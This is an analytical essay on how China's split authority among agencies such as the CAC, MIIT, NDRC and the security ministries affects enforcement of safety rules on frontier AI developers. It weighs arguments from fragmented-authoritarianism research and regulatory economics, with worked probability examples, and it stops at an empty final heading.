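# How divided bureaucratic authority affects enforcement of safety rules on advanced AI developers

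## What divided authority means and who regulates AI in China

Divided authority means that several agencies each hold part of the power to regulate the same firm or risk. This is roughly how China, the United States, the European Union and Britain all govern advanced AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Industry ministries, security services, science ministries, trade officials and internet regulators each have some claim to regulate them. The pattern is much older than AI. Freeman and Rossi (2012), in *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space*, explain why American lawmakers so often give agencies overlapping and fragmented mandates, and argue that merging agencies would not solve the resulting problems.

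In August 2026, the Chinese developer Z.ai delayed publishing the weights (trained parameters) of GLM-5.3, a model with strong hacking abilities. It planned to release the model as open-weight, so that anyone could download, run and modify it. Alongside the model's announcement, Z.ai published a ledger of 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. It restricted the most sensitive exploit features to vetted security partners. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Concordia AI, knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese lab had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds. Z.ai also conceded that it could not control how people modified the model once the weights were public, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

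Z.ai presented all this as its own decision. A less careful firm with a similar model might choose to release it, and the Chinese government would then have to intervene to prevent the release. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) has no doubt that the government can do this, "whether through legal or other means", and infers that officials did not see the models published so far as an unacceptable risk. That may well be right, but a particular office would have to learn of the danger, have the power to act on it, and use that power.

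### The enforcement chain

Enforcement has four steps: detecting a breach, judging it, ordering a remedy or penalty, and making sure the firm complies. One agency can do all four, but they may also be split among several. China's intelligence service or a testing institute under the industry ministry might be the first to notice the hacking ability of a model like GLM-5.3. Whether the danger outweighs the commercial and diplomatic value of an open release is partly a question for economic planners. The order could come from the internet regulator or, if the model were going abroad, from the commerce ministry. If the firm defied the order, the police might have to step in. Each time one body hands the case to another, the second has to receive the information, believe it and consider it important.

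Open weights make the early links more important than usual. A regulator can shut down an online service after something goes wrong, but it cannot recall a file that thousands of people have copied. *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), from China's national cybersecurity standards committee (TC260), says that users may remove, weaken or bypass an open model's safety mechanisms, and that nobody can repair every copy at once.

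### Overlap, gaps, joint consent and independent powers

An overlap is a matter that two or more agencies may regulate, though people often use the word more loosely for any matter that involves more than one agency. *The Dimensions of Allocations of Authority*, a chapter on regulatory design, adds the strict requirement that the agencies share both the subject and the function. Two agencies overlap if both may inspect a company's network and penalise it for what they find, but not if one writes security standards for networks and the other arrests intruders, because then they share only the subject.

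A gap is a matter that no agency has clear authority to regulate. The export controls that Beijing proposed in October 2026 may leave one. They cover 23 AI-related technologies, including large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots. But *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that, according to a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster, the controls would not apply to foreigners who use a Chinese model through a website, an app or an API (an interface through which other software calls the model). A foreign attacker could then get hacking help from a controlled model without any export taking place. Unless another agency's rules cover that user, no agency is responsible for stopping the attacker.

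When several agencies have authority over the same matter, enforcement depends on whether they must all agree before acting (joint consent) or any one of them may act alone (independent powers). If an order to stop a dangerous release needs the signatures of five agencies, any one of them can block the order by refusing to sign. If each agency can issue its own order, any one of them can stop the release. Joint consent can also make a release easier to stop when the consent is for the release itself. A developer that needs approval from all five agencies before publishing can be stopped by a single refusal.

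Confusing these arrangements leads to the wrong remedy. *Differentiating Coordination and Overlap in Banking Regulation* argues that banks tended to choose the most lenient supervisor because each supervisor had exclusive jurisdiction, but that American policymakers blamed overlap between supervisors, when more overlap might have helped.

### Capability controls and content controls

A content control is a rule about what a model says or shows to the public. One example is China's 2022 regulation on "deep synthesis", meaning synthetically generated text, images, audio and video. It bars the use of such tools for fake news and requires a conspicuous label on material that might mislead people (Sheehan, 2023, *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*). A capability control is a rule about what a model is able to do, such as aid a cyberattack or escape human control, or about who may obtain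 such a model. The proposed export controls are capability controls because they would restrict the transfer of a language model regardless of how it answers questions.

Checking a chatbot's answers for censorship violations and testing its hacking ability require different skills. An official who knows the censorship rules can spot a violation by reading the answers. Finding out whether the same chatbot can break into a hardened network takes security specialists, computing power and a realistic target to attack. A government can therefore be very good at the first job and poor at the second.

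The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet and data regulator, set up mandatory registration and pre-deployment testing for AI models, but for most of the past five years it concentrated on political risks, which Chinese officials call "content security". According to Sheehan's *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, the CAC and the bodies beneath it have begun to address AI-enabled cyberattacks, psychological harm and the risks of AI agents only in the last two years or so.

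### What each Chinese agency can do to a firm

Eight national bodies matter most to a Chinese AI developer. The pressure each can apply is more informative than its formal mandate, and ranges from the loss of a research grant to an arrest.

| Body | Mandate | Sanction or leverage over a firm | Ability to test models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) | Online content, data and algorithms; main enforcer of binding AI rules | Withhold registration of an AI service; order corrections or suspension; fine | Runs mandatory testing, strongest on content |
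| National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) | Economic planning, computing infrastructure | Withhold funding or project approval; intervene in sensitive technology and investment cases | Little of its own |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) | Industrial policy, technical standards, telecoms | Refuse or withdraw telecoms licences | Substantial, through its institutes |
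| Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) | Research strategy and funding | Withhold research money | Advises on science; not a model tester |
| Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) | Trade and export controls | Refuse an export licence | Not a model tester |
| Ministry of Public Security (MPS) | Policing, cybercrime, network security | Inspect networks, penalise poor security, open criminal cases | Security of networks more than abilities of models |
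| Ministry of State Security (MSS) | Intelligence and state security | Investigate and detain people in state-security cases | Takes part in testing for cyber vulnerabilities |
| State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) | Competition and consumer protection | Fine a firm; order it to end a practice | Not a model tester |

The CAC is the most important regulator for most developers because its registration system is the main clearance a generative AI service needs. Developers of foundational language models must also pass security assessments (Asia Society, *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, 2026). But the CAC seldom makes rules alone. According to Sheehan's 2023 paper, nine bodies signed the general guidance on algorithms of September 2021, four (the CAC, MIIT, MPS and SAMR) signed the binding rules on recommendation algorithms that December, and three signed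 the deep synthesis regulation. SAMR signed the recommendation rules because they also covered anti-competitive practices and price discrimination. It did not sign the deep synthesis regulation, which dealt with deepfakes. Each signatory can object to a rule before it is issued, but the list of signatories does not show who will enforce it.

The MPS, China's police ministry, also regulates companies through its cybersecurity bureau, which runs the graded protection system. This system sorts networks by the damage a breach would cause and sets security duties to match. Asia Society considers this an overlap with the CAC's authority over cyberspace. MOFCOM has a strong power in export controls but limited freedom to use it, because the NDRC can intervene in cases involving strategic technology or national security. The NDRC also coordinates AI policy informally across the ministries.

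MOST, by contrast, has lost influence. It led the early push for mandatory ethics reviews in sensitive areas of science, including AI, but MIIT took the lead when these became a final regulation in 2025. Responsibility for AI shifts between agencies like this every few years, so descriptions of who regulates it in China quickly go out of date.

The MSS is the hardest of the eight to observe. In a September 2026 article, its minister, Chen Yixin, named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities. His first concern was still the political risk of hostile forces using generative AI to spread rumours and incite confrontation. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that the article appeared in the CAC's own journal, so the two bodies are at least in contact. Chen also wanted China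 to establish a comprehensive system for preventing and controlling AI risks soon, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026), presumably because he thinks it does not yet have one.

### The technical bodies underneath

Bodies a level below the ministries do much of the detailed work. Under the CAC's guidance, the standards committee TC260 writes the technical standards for how developers should test a model. It recently set up a working group on AI safety and security, which Sheehan expects to become central to how China handles the risks of the most advanced models. CNCERT, the national cyber emergency response centre, is also under the CAC and works on compliance and risk management. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under MIIT, tests and evaluates AI systems and supports the ministry's standards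 work.

These bodies have started to look beyond content. TC260's new framework lists the spread of cyberattack ability as a separate risk, because a person with little training can now direct a complex attack in ordinary language. But its preface describes the purpose as building consensus on good practice, which is much weaker than an order. Chinese authorities have also begun building a safety benchmark for AI models, according to *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026). The concerns behind it include data leaks and hallucinations (confident false answers), but a model could do well on both and still be very good at hacking.

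Asia Society calls the underlying problem an expertise-authority gap, meaning that the people who can test models are not the ones who can give orders. It finds that no single body in China both specialises in evaluating the risks of the most advanced models and has authority over the areas those risks affect. The technical institutes also appear to lack the links with police and security channels that they would need to test models under classified conditions. The diagnosis seems fair, although the Cyberspace Administration of China can both test models and give orders where content is concerned.

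China had a chance to create a dedicated testing body in 2024, when foreign contacts advised it to form an AI safety institute if it wanted a place in a new international network. Sheehan heard that parts of the bureaucracy competed to control the institute. They settled on an association of existing organisations, the China AI Safety and Development Association, which does not test models itself, though several of its members do.

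### Party commissions and the problem of rank

A Chinese ministry can give binding orders to its own subordinates, but not to another body of the same rank. If the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) wants to hold back a model and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) wants it on the market, the CAC can argue, offer something in return, or appeal to someone who outranks both. Political scientists call policymaking through this sort of bargaining "fragmented authoritarianism".

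The appeal goes up to the Communist Party. Its central commissions, which are committees of senior leaders for broad fields such as cyberspace, science or the economy, stand above the ministries and give them political direction and approval. The commissions rarely deal with regulatory detail, and the ministries, the CAC and the NDRC have issued nearly all of China's AI regulations. Some agencies also serve as a commission's office, which gives them more influence than their formal rank suggests. The CAC is the office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, led by Cai Qi, Xi Jinping's chief of staff. The CAC's director, Zhuang Rongwen, is also a deputy head of the Party's Propaganda Department, which helps explain the agency's attention to content. Since 2023 MOST has housed the office of the Central Science and Technology Commission, led by Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang.

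These lines of command meet only near the top. Cai oversees the cyberspace system, Ding's portfolio covers science and formally the NDRC, a third leader, Zhang Guoqing, supervises MIIT, and the MSS reports to the Party's political-legal body. If the internet regulator and the industry ministry disagreed over a dangerous model, it is therefore unclear who below the most senior leadership could settle the dispute. Such a dispute could arise soon. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, see Beijing moving towards a system in which frontier capabilities face a security review and the most sensitive models stay inside China. Some agency would have to run that review with help from others it cannot command.

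Observers disagree about how divided authority affects enforcement. Some argue that it weakens enforcement because firms and reluctant ministries can exploit disagreements and gaps between agencies. Others argue that it protects enforcement because one regulator may stop a dangerous model that another misses or ignores. Still others think political leaders matter more than how authority is divided, because leaders' priorities determine whether anyone acts against a powerful firm.

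## The case that split mandates weaken enforcement

*Policy making in China* (Lieberthal and Oksenberg, 1988) is the classic statement of this view. Kjeld Erik Brødsgaard, a scholar of the Chinese state, credits the book with the term "fragmented authoritarianism". In this model, authority is fragmented below China's top leaders, where getting anything done often requires several agencies of equal rank to agree.

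The economic reforms that began in the late 1970s worsened the fragmentation. Leaders punished officials less often for backing proposals that lost, so officials argued harder for them. Many agencies and local governments also gained income outside the central budget, which made them less responsive to demands from above.

### Agreement among equals

*Bureaucracy, Politics, and Decision Making in Post-Mao China* (Lieberthal and Lampton, 1992) collects work by twelve scholars, including the editors, on how far the model holds. According to Susan Shirk's chapter, when the ministries' representatives agree on a policy, the level above automatically ratifies it. When they disagree, the dispute goes up a level, and if the higher officials cannot agree either, nothing happens unless Party leaders impose a solution.

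An official who dislikes a proposal therefore has to guess how the leaders above would rule. It makes sense to compromise early if they are likely to rule against the official's ministry, but there is more reason to hold out if they are divided. By the late 1980s so many disputes were reaching the State Council, China's cabinet, that its standing committee spent much of its twice-weekly meetings on fairly minor ones. Ministries took five years to settle which of them would run production of refrigerators and washing machines. The State Council's secretary-general complained that "too many people exercise veto in our public organs".

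Policies that survive this process tend to be weak. Shirk found that the need for consensus favoured policies under which nobody lost very much, and that officials delayed or watered down radical changes. Agencies then dilute policies further when they carry them out. The economist Barry Naughton described an "implementation bias", in which whoever implements a central initiative bends it towards their own interests. Melanie Manion, who studied the retirement of officials, found that middle-ranking bureaucrats treated a vague policy much as if there were no policy. Compromise often produces this kind of vagueness. A safety rule that the internet regulator and the industry ministry could both accept might leave "serious risk" undefined, which would give officials an excuse not to apply the rule.

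### The arithmetic of consent

Suppose an order to stop the release of a dangerous model needs the consent of four agencies, and each would consent with probability 0.8. If their decisions are independent, the probability that the order goes out is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41.

A single agency with the same judgement would issue the order 80% of the time. Four agencies would match that rate only if each consented about 95% of the time.

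The figure of 0.41 is an illustration, not an estimate for China. It assumes independence, meaning that knowing one agency's answer would not help anyone predict another's. That is unlikely to be true, because the agencies see some of the same evidence and answer to the same Party. If all four always gave the same answer, the probability would be 0.8, and adding agencies would do no harm. But conflicting interests can also push the probability below 0.41. If no two agencies ever refused at the same time, it would fall to 0.2.

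Officials can also call another meeting after a refusal. If each round of talks had a new 0.41 chance of agreement, the agencies would need about two and a half rounds on average. The delay might not matter much for a fine, but it matters a great deal for an open-weight model, because the developer may publish the weights between the first and second rounds.

In theory a senior leader can break the deadlock. David Lampton's chapter gives several reasons why one might not: the leader may not know enough to decide, may not care, may lack the means to enforce a decision, or may be part of a divided leadership. Lack of knowledge seems especially likely when the dispute is about what a model can do.

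Agencies can also demand concessions in exchange for their consent. When China built the Gezhouba Dam, the Ministry of Communications, which ran inland shipping, wanted more lock capacity. It could demand this freely because another ministry would pay for it. An industry ministry could similarly ask for a shorter suspension or a narrower order against an AI developer, while the police and the internet regulator would have to deal with the consequences if the model later helped criminals.

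### Waiting for someone else

Divided authority may weaken enforcement even when no agency has a veto. The agency that acts against a powerful firm spends its own staff time and faces the political friction, while every agency benefits if the danger goes away. Each therefore has some reason to wait for another to act.

Game theorists call this the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose an agency loses *c* by acting, every agency gains *b* if the release is stopped, and *b* is larger than *c*. A lone regulator would always act. If *n* identical agencies cannot coordinate and each is indifferent between acting and waiting, the probability that nobody acts is (*c*/*b*) raised to the power *n*/(*n* − 1). If the gain is five times the loss, this probability is 4% with two agencies and about 12% with four.

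In China, it is often unclear which agency should lead, although agencies do talk to one another and a clear lead would remove much of the problem. Asia Society describes a familiar pattern in which many institutions can claim an interest in an issue while its ownership "remains blurred". Lampton found that leaders at all levels were reluctant to act before competing bureaucracies had reached a consensus.

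### Gaps and friendly ministries

The Chinese state divides its work by subject, but a single AI model can matter for hacking, biology, military planning and economic growth at once, so some dangers will not clearly belong to any one agency. Version 2.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework (2025) lists nuclear, biological and chemical misuse as risks. Yet according to Asia Society, China's technical institutes do not seem to have built close relationships with the country's biosecurity experts. It is hard to say who would test models for these misuse risks and who would act on the results.

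Overlapping mandates also cause problems when nobody can settle where one ends. *Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI* (2025), a comparison of AI governance frameworks, lists the overlapping mandates of China's cyberspace, industry and market regulators among the weaknesses of the Chinese system. It also criticises vague legal terms such as "public opinion mobilization capability". In some countries, a court decides which agency has jurisdiction. Shirk found that China in the 1980s had no independent court that could do this, so every such dispute went back to the government and the Party.

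Firms may benefit from divided authority by turning to the agency most sympathetic to them. Chinese AI developers cannot choose their main regulator as some American banks could, because a firm cannot register its chatbot with the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) instead of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). But a firm can ask a sympathetic ministry to argue on its behalf, and where enforcement needs joint consent, that ministry can block it alone. Shirk reports that in the 1980s, some joint ventures even had to give every agency with a say a percentage of the profits to win approval.

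AI developers are most likely to find an ally in a ministry whose job is to make the industry grow. Shirk points out that the Chinese government designed its ministries to represent their sectors, though Chinese newspapers used to condemn "selfish departmentalism". In 1953, China's economic bureaucracy had more than ten ministries for industry and only one for agriculture, and agriculture continued to receive too little investment for decades.

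In AI, MIIT and the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) promote the firms they help to regulate. The NDRC leads the government's "AI+" plan to spread the technology through the economy. According to Sheehan, it took on its coordinating role after ChatGPT revealed an alarming gap between China and the United States, and since mid-2023 it has been listed second among the signatories of key regulations.

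The final version of China's generative AI regulation, issued in July 2023, was less restrictive than the draft and called for equal emphasis on development and security. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, link the change to the Party's wish to revive growth after the Covid lockdowns. Party leaders may therefore have wanted a softer rule even without pressure from economic agencies seeking to protect their firms.

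### Experts without authority

Clearer mandates would not solve a further problem, the gap between expertise and authority. In June 2026, Asia Society's Center for China Analysis argued that talks between China and the United States on AI safety would struggle because neither government had brought together the ability to test models, authority over national security, knowledge of industrial policy, diplomatic coordination and access to top leaders. Without that combination, it said, a president's endorsement produces "a channel rather than a process".

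The same reasoning applies to enforcement at home, where the gap can weaken every step. An institute that cannot order a developer to hand over a model may never detect the danger. Even if it does, it must convince an official who cannot repeat the test. The developer's own engineers will probably know the model better than anyone in government, and they have an interest in playing down the risk. The official may let a dangerous model through by trusting them, or hold back harmless models by trusting nobody. The agency that orders a fix will also have trouble checking whether it works.

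Split authority is only part of the cause. A single regulator with no testers would have the same gap between testing and enforcement, and a government with divided authority could narrow it by requiring its enforcement agency to act on a testing institute's findings. The United States has a version of the problem, since CAISI, its main testing body, depends on voluntary agreements with developers. Still, division makes the gap harder to close because one agency has to give up staff or power.

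Asia Society also considers the division partly deliberate, calling China's AI governance "fragmented by design", with agencies that check one another's authority. Since the Party congress of 2022, Xi Jinping has balanced the portfolios of senior leaders and avoided giving any one of them the whole AI agenda. If that is right, the division is useful to Xi, who is also best placed to change it.

### Rivalry over AI rules

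There is good evidence that Chinese agencies have competed over AI. *China's New AI Governance Initiatives Shouldn't Be Ignored* (Sheehan, 2022) describes how three of them promoted different ways of governing it in the second half of 2021. The CAC wrote binding rules, starting with thirty draft provisions on the recommendation algorithms behind news apps and video feeds. Its main concern was the algorithms' influence on public opinion. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), MIIT's research institute, favoured technical testing. It published a white paper on "trustworthy AI" with a research lab at the online retailer JD, and that November it issued its first certificates, which were for facial recognition systems. The Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) asked companies and universities to set up their own ethics committees.

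Sheehan thought the CAC was in the strongest position because it had the most mature approach and the most bureaucratic power. He also thought the three approaches complemented each other. The CAC wanted companies to explain how their algorithms worked, and CAICT was likely to provide the tools for judging those explanations. The CAC's three-year plan for governing algorithms mentioned both trustworthy algorithms and ethics committees, probably because the other two bodies had asked for this. Competition seems to have added to the rules in this case, which is evidence against the idea that bargaining always dilutes them.

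MOST later lost the lead on AI ethics review to MIIT. General rules on reviewing research ethics came out in 2023. Sheehan dates the final AI regulation to 2025, but only the draft came out that year. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Industry and Information Technology adopted trial measures for ethical review*, public consultation began in August 2025 and the agencies issued the final measures on 20 March 2026. The draft required organisations that create AI models to set up an ethics committee or pay for an outside one. According to CSET's translation of the draft, *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, the committees were to confirm that the technology neither endangered lives nor undermined the Party-led social order.

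The handover was only partial. Ten departments issued the final measures, and SESEC's *China Issues New Regulations on AI Ethics Review for Responsible Development* reports that MOST kept overall coordination while MIIT and other authorities became responsible for implementation and supervision. According to Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026), MIIT launched a pilot programme in May 2026 that will start in regions with national pilot zones for industrial uses of AI. A sceptic could reasonably worry that the ministry promoting AI in those zones also supervises its ethics. But a binding duty to review is stronger than the voluntary committees MOST encouraged in 2021.

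In 2023 the government also moved some of the CAC's power over data to a new National Data Administration under the NDRC. The CAC had concentrated on restricting how firms used data, whereas the new body was supposed to promote the use of data in the economy. Its first director came from the CAC, which Sheehan thinks may have been a political compromise. When the new body tried to inventory the data that companies held, some companies reportedly resisted. Asia Society attributes their resistance to the commercial value of the data and does not suggest that they were playing one agency off against another.

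The contest over an AI safety institute is more relevant to dangerous capabilities. In July 2024 the Party's leadership set a goal of establishing a system for supervising AI safety. Over the following months, rival groups in Beijing and Shanghai set up institutions, and websites appeared claiming to represent a Chinese institute. Zeng Yi, a scientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, had already announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June. In February 2025 the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) launched in Paris as a network of existing organisations, which spared the government from choosing a winner among the rivals.

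In mid-2025, Singer and colleagues found no sign that CnAISDA had its own staff, research teams or budget, and its website was only in English. Britain's institute began with £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* describes CnAISDA as "more of an engagement platform than a supervision system", though it reports that an NDRC official has publicly confirmed the government's backing. At a Shanghai conference in July 2025, Chinese developers renewed their voluntary safety commitments under CnAISDA's name. DeepSeek had signed the first round in December 2024 but was missing from the second.

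China might have chosen a network even if its agencies had not been rivals. Canada, France and India also built their institutes out of existing organisations. The Chinese government mainly wanted a body to represent it abroad, and a network can do that without placing new requirements on developers at home.

### From rivalry to weak enforcement

All these disputes were about who would write rules or run an institution. None involved a developer that broke a rule and escaped punishment because agencies disagreed. Ministries can fight over a regulation for years and then leave one of them to enforce it without interference. The CAC, for example, prevailed in the dispute over algorithms and became the main enforcer of the rules it had written.

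Bargaining can also arise where authority is concentrated. Andrew Walder's chapter in Lieberthal and Lampton's volume examined how Chinese cities set the finances of their enterprises. Power over budgets was concentrated at city level, but bargaining was still common because prices were distorted and the rules were unclear. If the same is true of AI, merging the agencies would move their disputes inside a single agency without ending them.

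The original model of fragmented authoritarianism was also based on a narrow part of the state. Lieberthal divided China's bureaucracy into six clusters, including economic agencies, propaganda and education, the civilian security services and the military, but the research covered essentially only the economic cluster. Contributors who looked at education, personnel and the military found much less bargaining, and nobody had enough access to the security services to say much about them. This matters for AI because the CAC grew close to the propaganda system and the police belong to the security cluster. The model may therefore fit the NDRC and MIIT well but be a poor description of how the CAC treats a noncompliant chatbot.

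A dispute over a dangerous open-weight model looks more like the cases that the bargaining theory was built on. Lieberthal concluded that bargaining is most likely when tangible resources are at stake, the parties need each other, and no clear rules govern the decision. An AI model can be worth a great deal of money, the testers and the agencies with legal powers need each other, and China has little settled practice for stopping a release because of what a model can do. The argument that division weakens enforcement is therefore more convincing for capability controls than for content controls.

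Direct evidence will be hard to get. Foreign scholars in the 1980s could interview officials up to about the rank of vice-minister, but Chinese officials considered direct questions about the security services inappropriate. Sheehan warns that parts of his account of today's turf wars are informed speculation. Failed bargaining is especially easy to miss because agencies publish the rules they agree on but rarely disclose the orders they could not agree on. An outsider cannot tell whether a release went ahead because four agencies were deadlocked or because all four considered it safe.

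## The case that several regulators are safer than one

People who defend divided authority worry less about agencies quarrelling than about a single agency failing with no other to back it up. The classic defence is *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969), by the political scientist Martin Landau. Landau recalls a flight on which the pilot landed safely despite a rudder problem and later explained that he had compensated with other features of the aircraft. Landau concluded that an airliner is reliable because it is "a very redundant system", and he defended duplication in government on similar grounds. A second agency may look wasteful while the first is working properly, but it serves as a backup when the first fails.

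Freeman and Rossi give an example from offshore drilling. If the agency responsible for drilling safety enforced its standards laxly, a Coast Guard inspection of the same rig might still find a violation.

### More chances to act, and more false alarms

Suppose any of four agencies can stop the release of a dangerous model on its own, and each does so with probability 0.3. If their decisions are independent, the probability that at least one acts is

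1 − 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.76.

Four mediocre regulators, any of which could act alone, would stop about three dangerous releases in four. If all four had to consent before any could act, they would stop fewer than one in a hundred.

Independent powers also produce more false alarms, because any agency can block a harmless model by mistake. Laffont (2000), in *Multiregulation and Development*, sets out the trade-off, drawing on work by the economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz. Let *p*₁ be the probability that a regulator approves a bad project, and *p*₂ the probability that it rejects a good one. A second regulator with the power to block changes the outcome only if the first has approved. The chance that the first approves a bad project and the second catches it is *p*₁(1 − *p*₁). The chance that the first approves a good project and the second wrongly stops it is *p*₂(1 − *p*₂). If a share *ν* of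 projects are good, a good one is worth *W* and a bad one costs *V*, the second regulator is worth having when

(1 − *ν*) *p*₁(1 − *p*₁) *V* > *ν* *p*₂(1 − *p*₂) *W*.

Suppose both errors have probability 0.2 and one model in twenty is dangerous. Two regulators would let through 4% of dangerous models, compared with 20% for one, but they would also block 36% of safe models, up from 20%. Adding the second regulator is therefore worthwhile only if a dangerous release does more than 19 times as much harm as a safe release does good. A freely downloadable model that can break into hospital networks might well do that much harm, but a chatbot that sometimes gives a politically awkward answer probably would not.

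Laffont thinks the extra check from having several regulators makes most sense for threats to public health or security. He also finds that the case for it can weaken as the regulators' judgement gets worse, though he warns that other theoretical models might not give this result. If he is right, the case may be weaker for AI, because many of the agencies with the power to block an AI model cannot test one.

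### Why splitting regulators makes collusion harder

Agencies also fail because firms win them over. Laffont and Martimort (1999), in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior*, argue that a government can make this harder by dividing regulatory tasks and sources of information among several agencies. Laffont's later paper shows the mechanism more simply, using a related model he developed with Mathieu Meleu.

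A government pays a firm to supply a public service. The firm's costs are either high or low, and only the firm knows which. A low-cost firm can claim its costs are high and keep the difference as extra profit, which economists call an information rent. To prevent this, the government hires regulators to look for proof that costs are low. There are two places to look, and each yields either proof or nothing. Nobody can forge the proof, but a regulator who finds it can hide it in return for a bribe.

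The firm would pay up to its whole rent, *R*, for the regulator's silence. Secret deals are awkward to arrange, so the bribe is worth only *kR* to the regulator, where *k* is between 0 and 1. The government can keep the regulator honest by paying a reward of at least *kR* for reporting proof. If one regulator searches both places, it can sell its silence whenever either search succeeds, so the government must pay the full reward each time.

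Suppose each place has its own regulator, and neither knows what the other has found. A regulator with proof can sell its silence only if the other has found nothing, because once the other reports proof, the rent disappears and the firm has no reason to pay anyone. The bribe is therefore worth less on average, so a smaller reward can beat it. Suppose each search of a low-cost firm succeeds half the time, independently of the other. A single regulator searching both places finds proof 75% of the time, and the expected reward is 0.75*kR*. With two regulators, exactly one has proof 50% of the time, and the expected reward falls to 0.5*kR*.

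The 1999 model also assumes that regulators demand only bribes the firm would pay whatever its private characteristics. A regulator that knows only part of the firm's business must therefore keep its demand low enough for any kind of firm to agree.

Laffont thinks the main weakness of this line of argument is its assumption that the regulators do not collude with one another. In the simpler model, each regulator must also decide whether to take a bribe before learning what the other has found. If they could share their findings first, keeping them honest would cost as much as with a single regulator. This work, which led to Laffont and Meleu's *Separation of Powers and Development* (2001), also allows for the possibility that specialised regulators find it easier to strike deals with the firms they know well.

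An AI developer might bribe an official at one institute with a future job instead of cash, and the official might then hide a test result showing that a model is good at hacking. But the developer would gain nothing if a second institute had found the same ability and reported it.

This works only if both institutes are likely to find the same thing, whereas backups are most useful when they fail for different reasons. A government worried about honest mistakes should therefore want its agencies to look in different places, while one worried about corruption should want some of them to look in the same place. China's leaders may be worried about corruption, which would fit Asia Society's view that the fragmentation of Chinese AI governance is partly deliberate.

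### Lobbying, different missions and the abuse of power

Firms can also influence regulators legally. Laffont and Martimort (1998), in *Transaction Costs, Institutional Design and the Separation of Powers*, argue that a single agency dealing with every interest group helps those groups coordinate their influence. Freeman and Rossi point out that with several agencies, a firm has to spread its lobbying more widely, and an agency that resists may make up for one that gives in. This protection disappears under joint consent.

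Agencies with different missions may also notice different harms. China's internet regulator is well placed to spot political content, and its police are well placed to spot a poorly secured network. A health official might be the first to worry about advice on growing pathogens. Freeman and Rossi think hearing from an agency with a different mission can open up a closed culture in which officials reinforce one another's views.

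Incentives, as well as expertise, can favor having several regulators. Laffont describes a model by Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole in which officials earn rewards only when their evidence leads to a decision. An official who has found evidence for one side has no reason to look for evidence for the other, because conflicting evidence leads to no decision and a smaller reward. The solution is to have two advocates, each looking for evidence for one side. By this reasoning, China's industry ministry should not both promote AI and supervise its ethics. But separation makes coordination harder, and Laffont calls it an empirical question whether the benefits outweigh that drawback.

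Another argument for dividing authority is that it protects the developer. A regulator that writes the rules, investigates, judges and punishes can turn all those powers against a company that has fallen out of favour. This is a concern in democracies too, as the US government's dispute with the developer Anthropic suggests. American workplace safety law addresses the problem by having one agency set standards and inspect workplaces while a separate commission hears the cases against employers. In Freeman and Rossi's view, more coordination could undermine this division.

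A developer that fears such treatment also has a reason to hide what it knows. In some of the models Laffont reviews, regulators that do not cooperate cannot extract as much from a firm later, so the firm reveals more at the start. Such early disclosure would be valuable in AI, where the developer usually knows most about its own model.

Protecting developers and protecting the public call for different kinds of division. Arbitrary punishment is harder when the investigator and the judge are separate, but easier when four agencies can each shut a company down, because a vindictive government then needs only one of them to cooperate.

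### Free-riding and shared blind spots

Agencies react to one another, unlike the parts of an aircraft. *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (Ting, 2003) models a political leader who decides how many agencies should handle a task. Each agency has its own policy aims and chooses how much effort to make. Extra agencies can help the leader when their aims differ from the leader's. They help less if even one agency has roughly the same aims as the leader, and several agencies may then achieve less than one because each leaves the work to the others.

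In the earlier example, a lone agency stops a dangerous release with probability 0.3. Four agencies together would do worse than one only if free-riding cut each agency's probability below about 0.085. That is a large drop, so a little free-riding would not undermine the case for redundancy.

Ting also finds that redundancy can be unnecessary if the leader can take a task away from an agency. This seems easier in China, where the lead on AI ethics review passed from the science ministry to the industry ministry within a few years. According to Freeman and Rossi, the US Congress rarely abolishes or merges agencies, because committees, officials and interest groups all defend the existing arrangement. Even in China, leaders must first notice that an agency is failing, and they may not find out that it missed a model's dangerous ability until someone uses the model to cause harm.

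Several agencies can also miss the same danger. Suppose half of all dangerous models have an ability that no agency knows how to test for, and each agency stops the other half with probability 0.6. Each agency still stops 30% of dangerous models overall. But the probability that at least one of the four acts is now

0.5 × (1 − 0.4⁴) ≈ 0.49,

well below 0.76, and a hundred agencies could not raise it above 0.5. Shared blind spots are quite likely in AI. Agencies may use the same benchmarks or follow the same technical standards, and those with no testers of their own may all believe the developer.

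### Coordinating agencies without merging them

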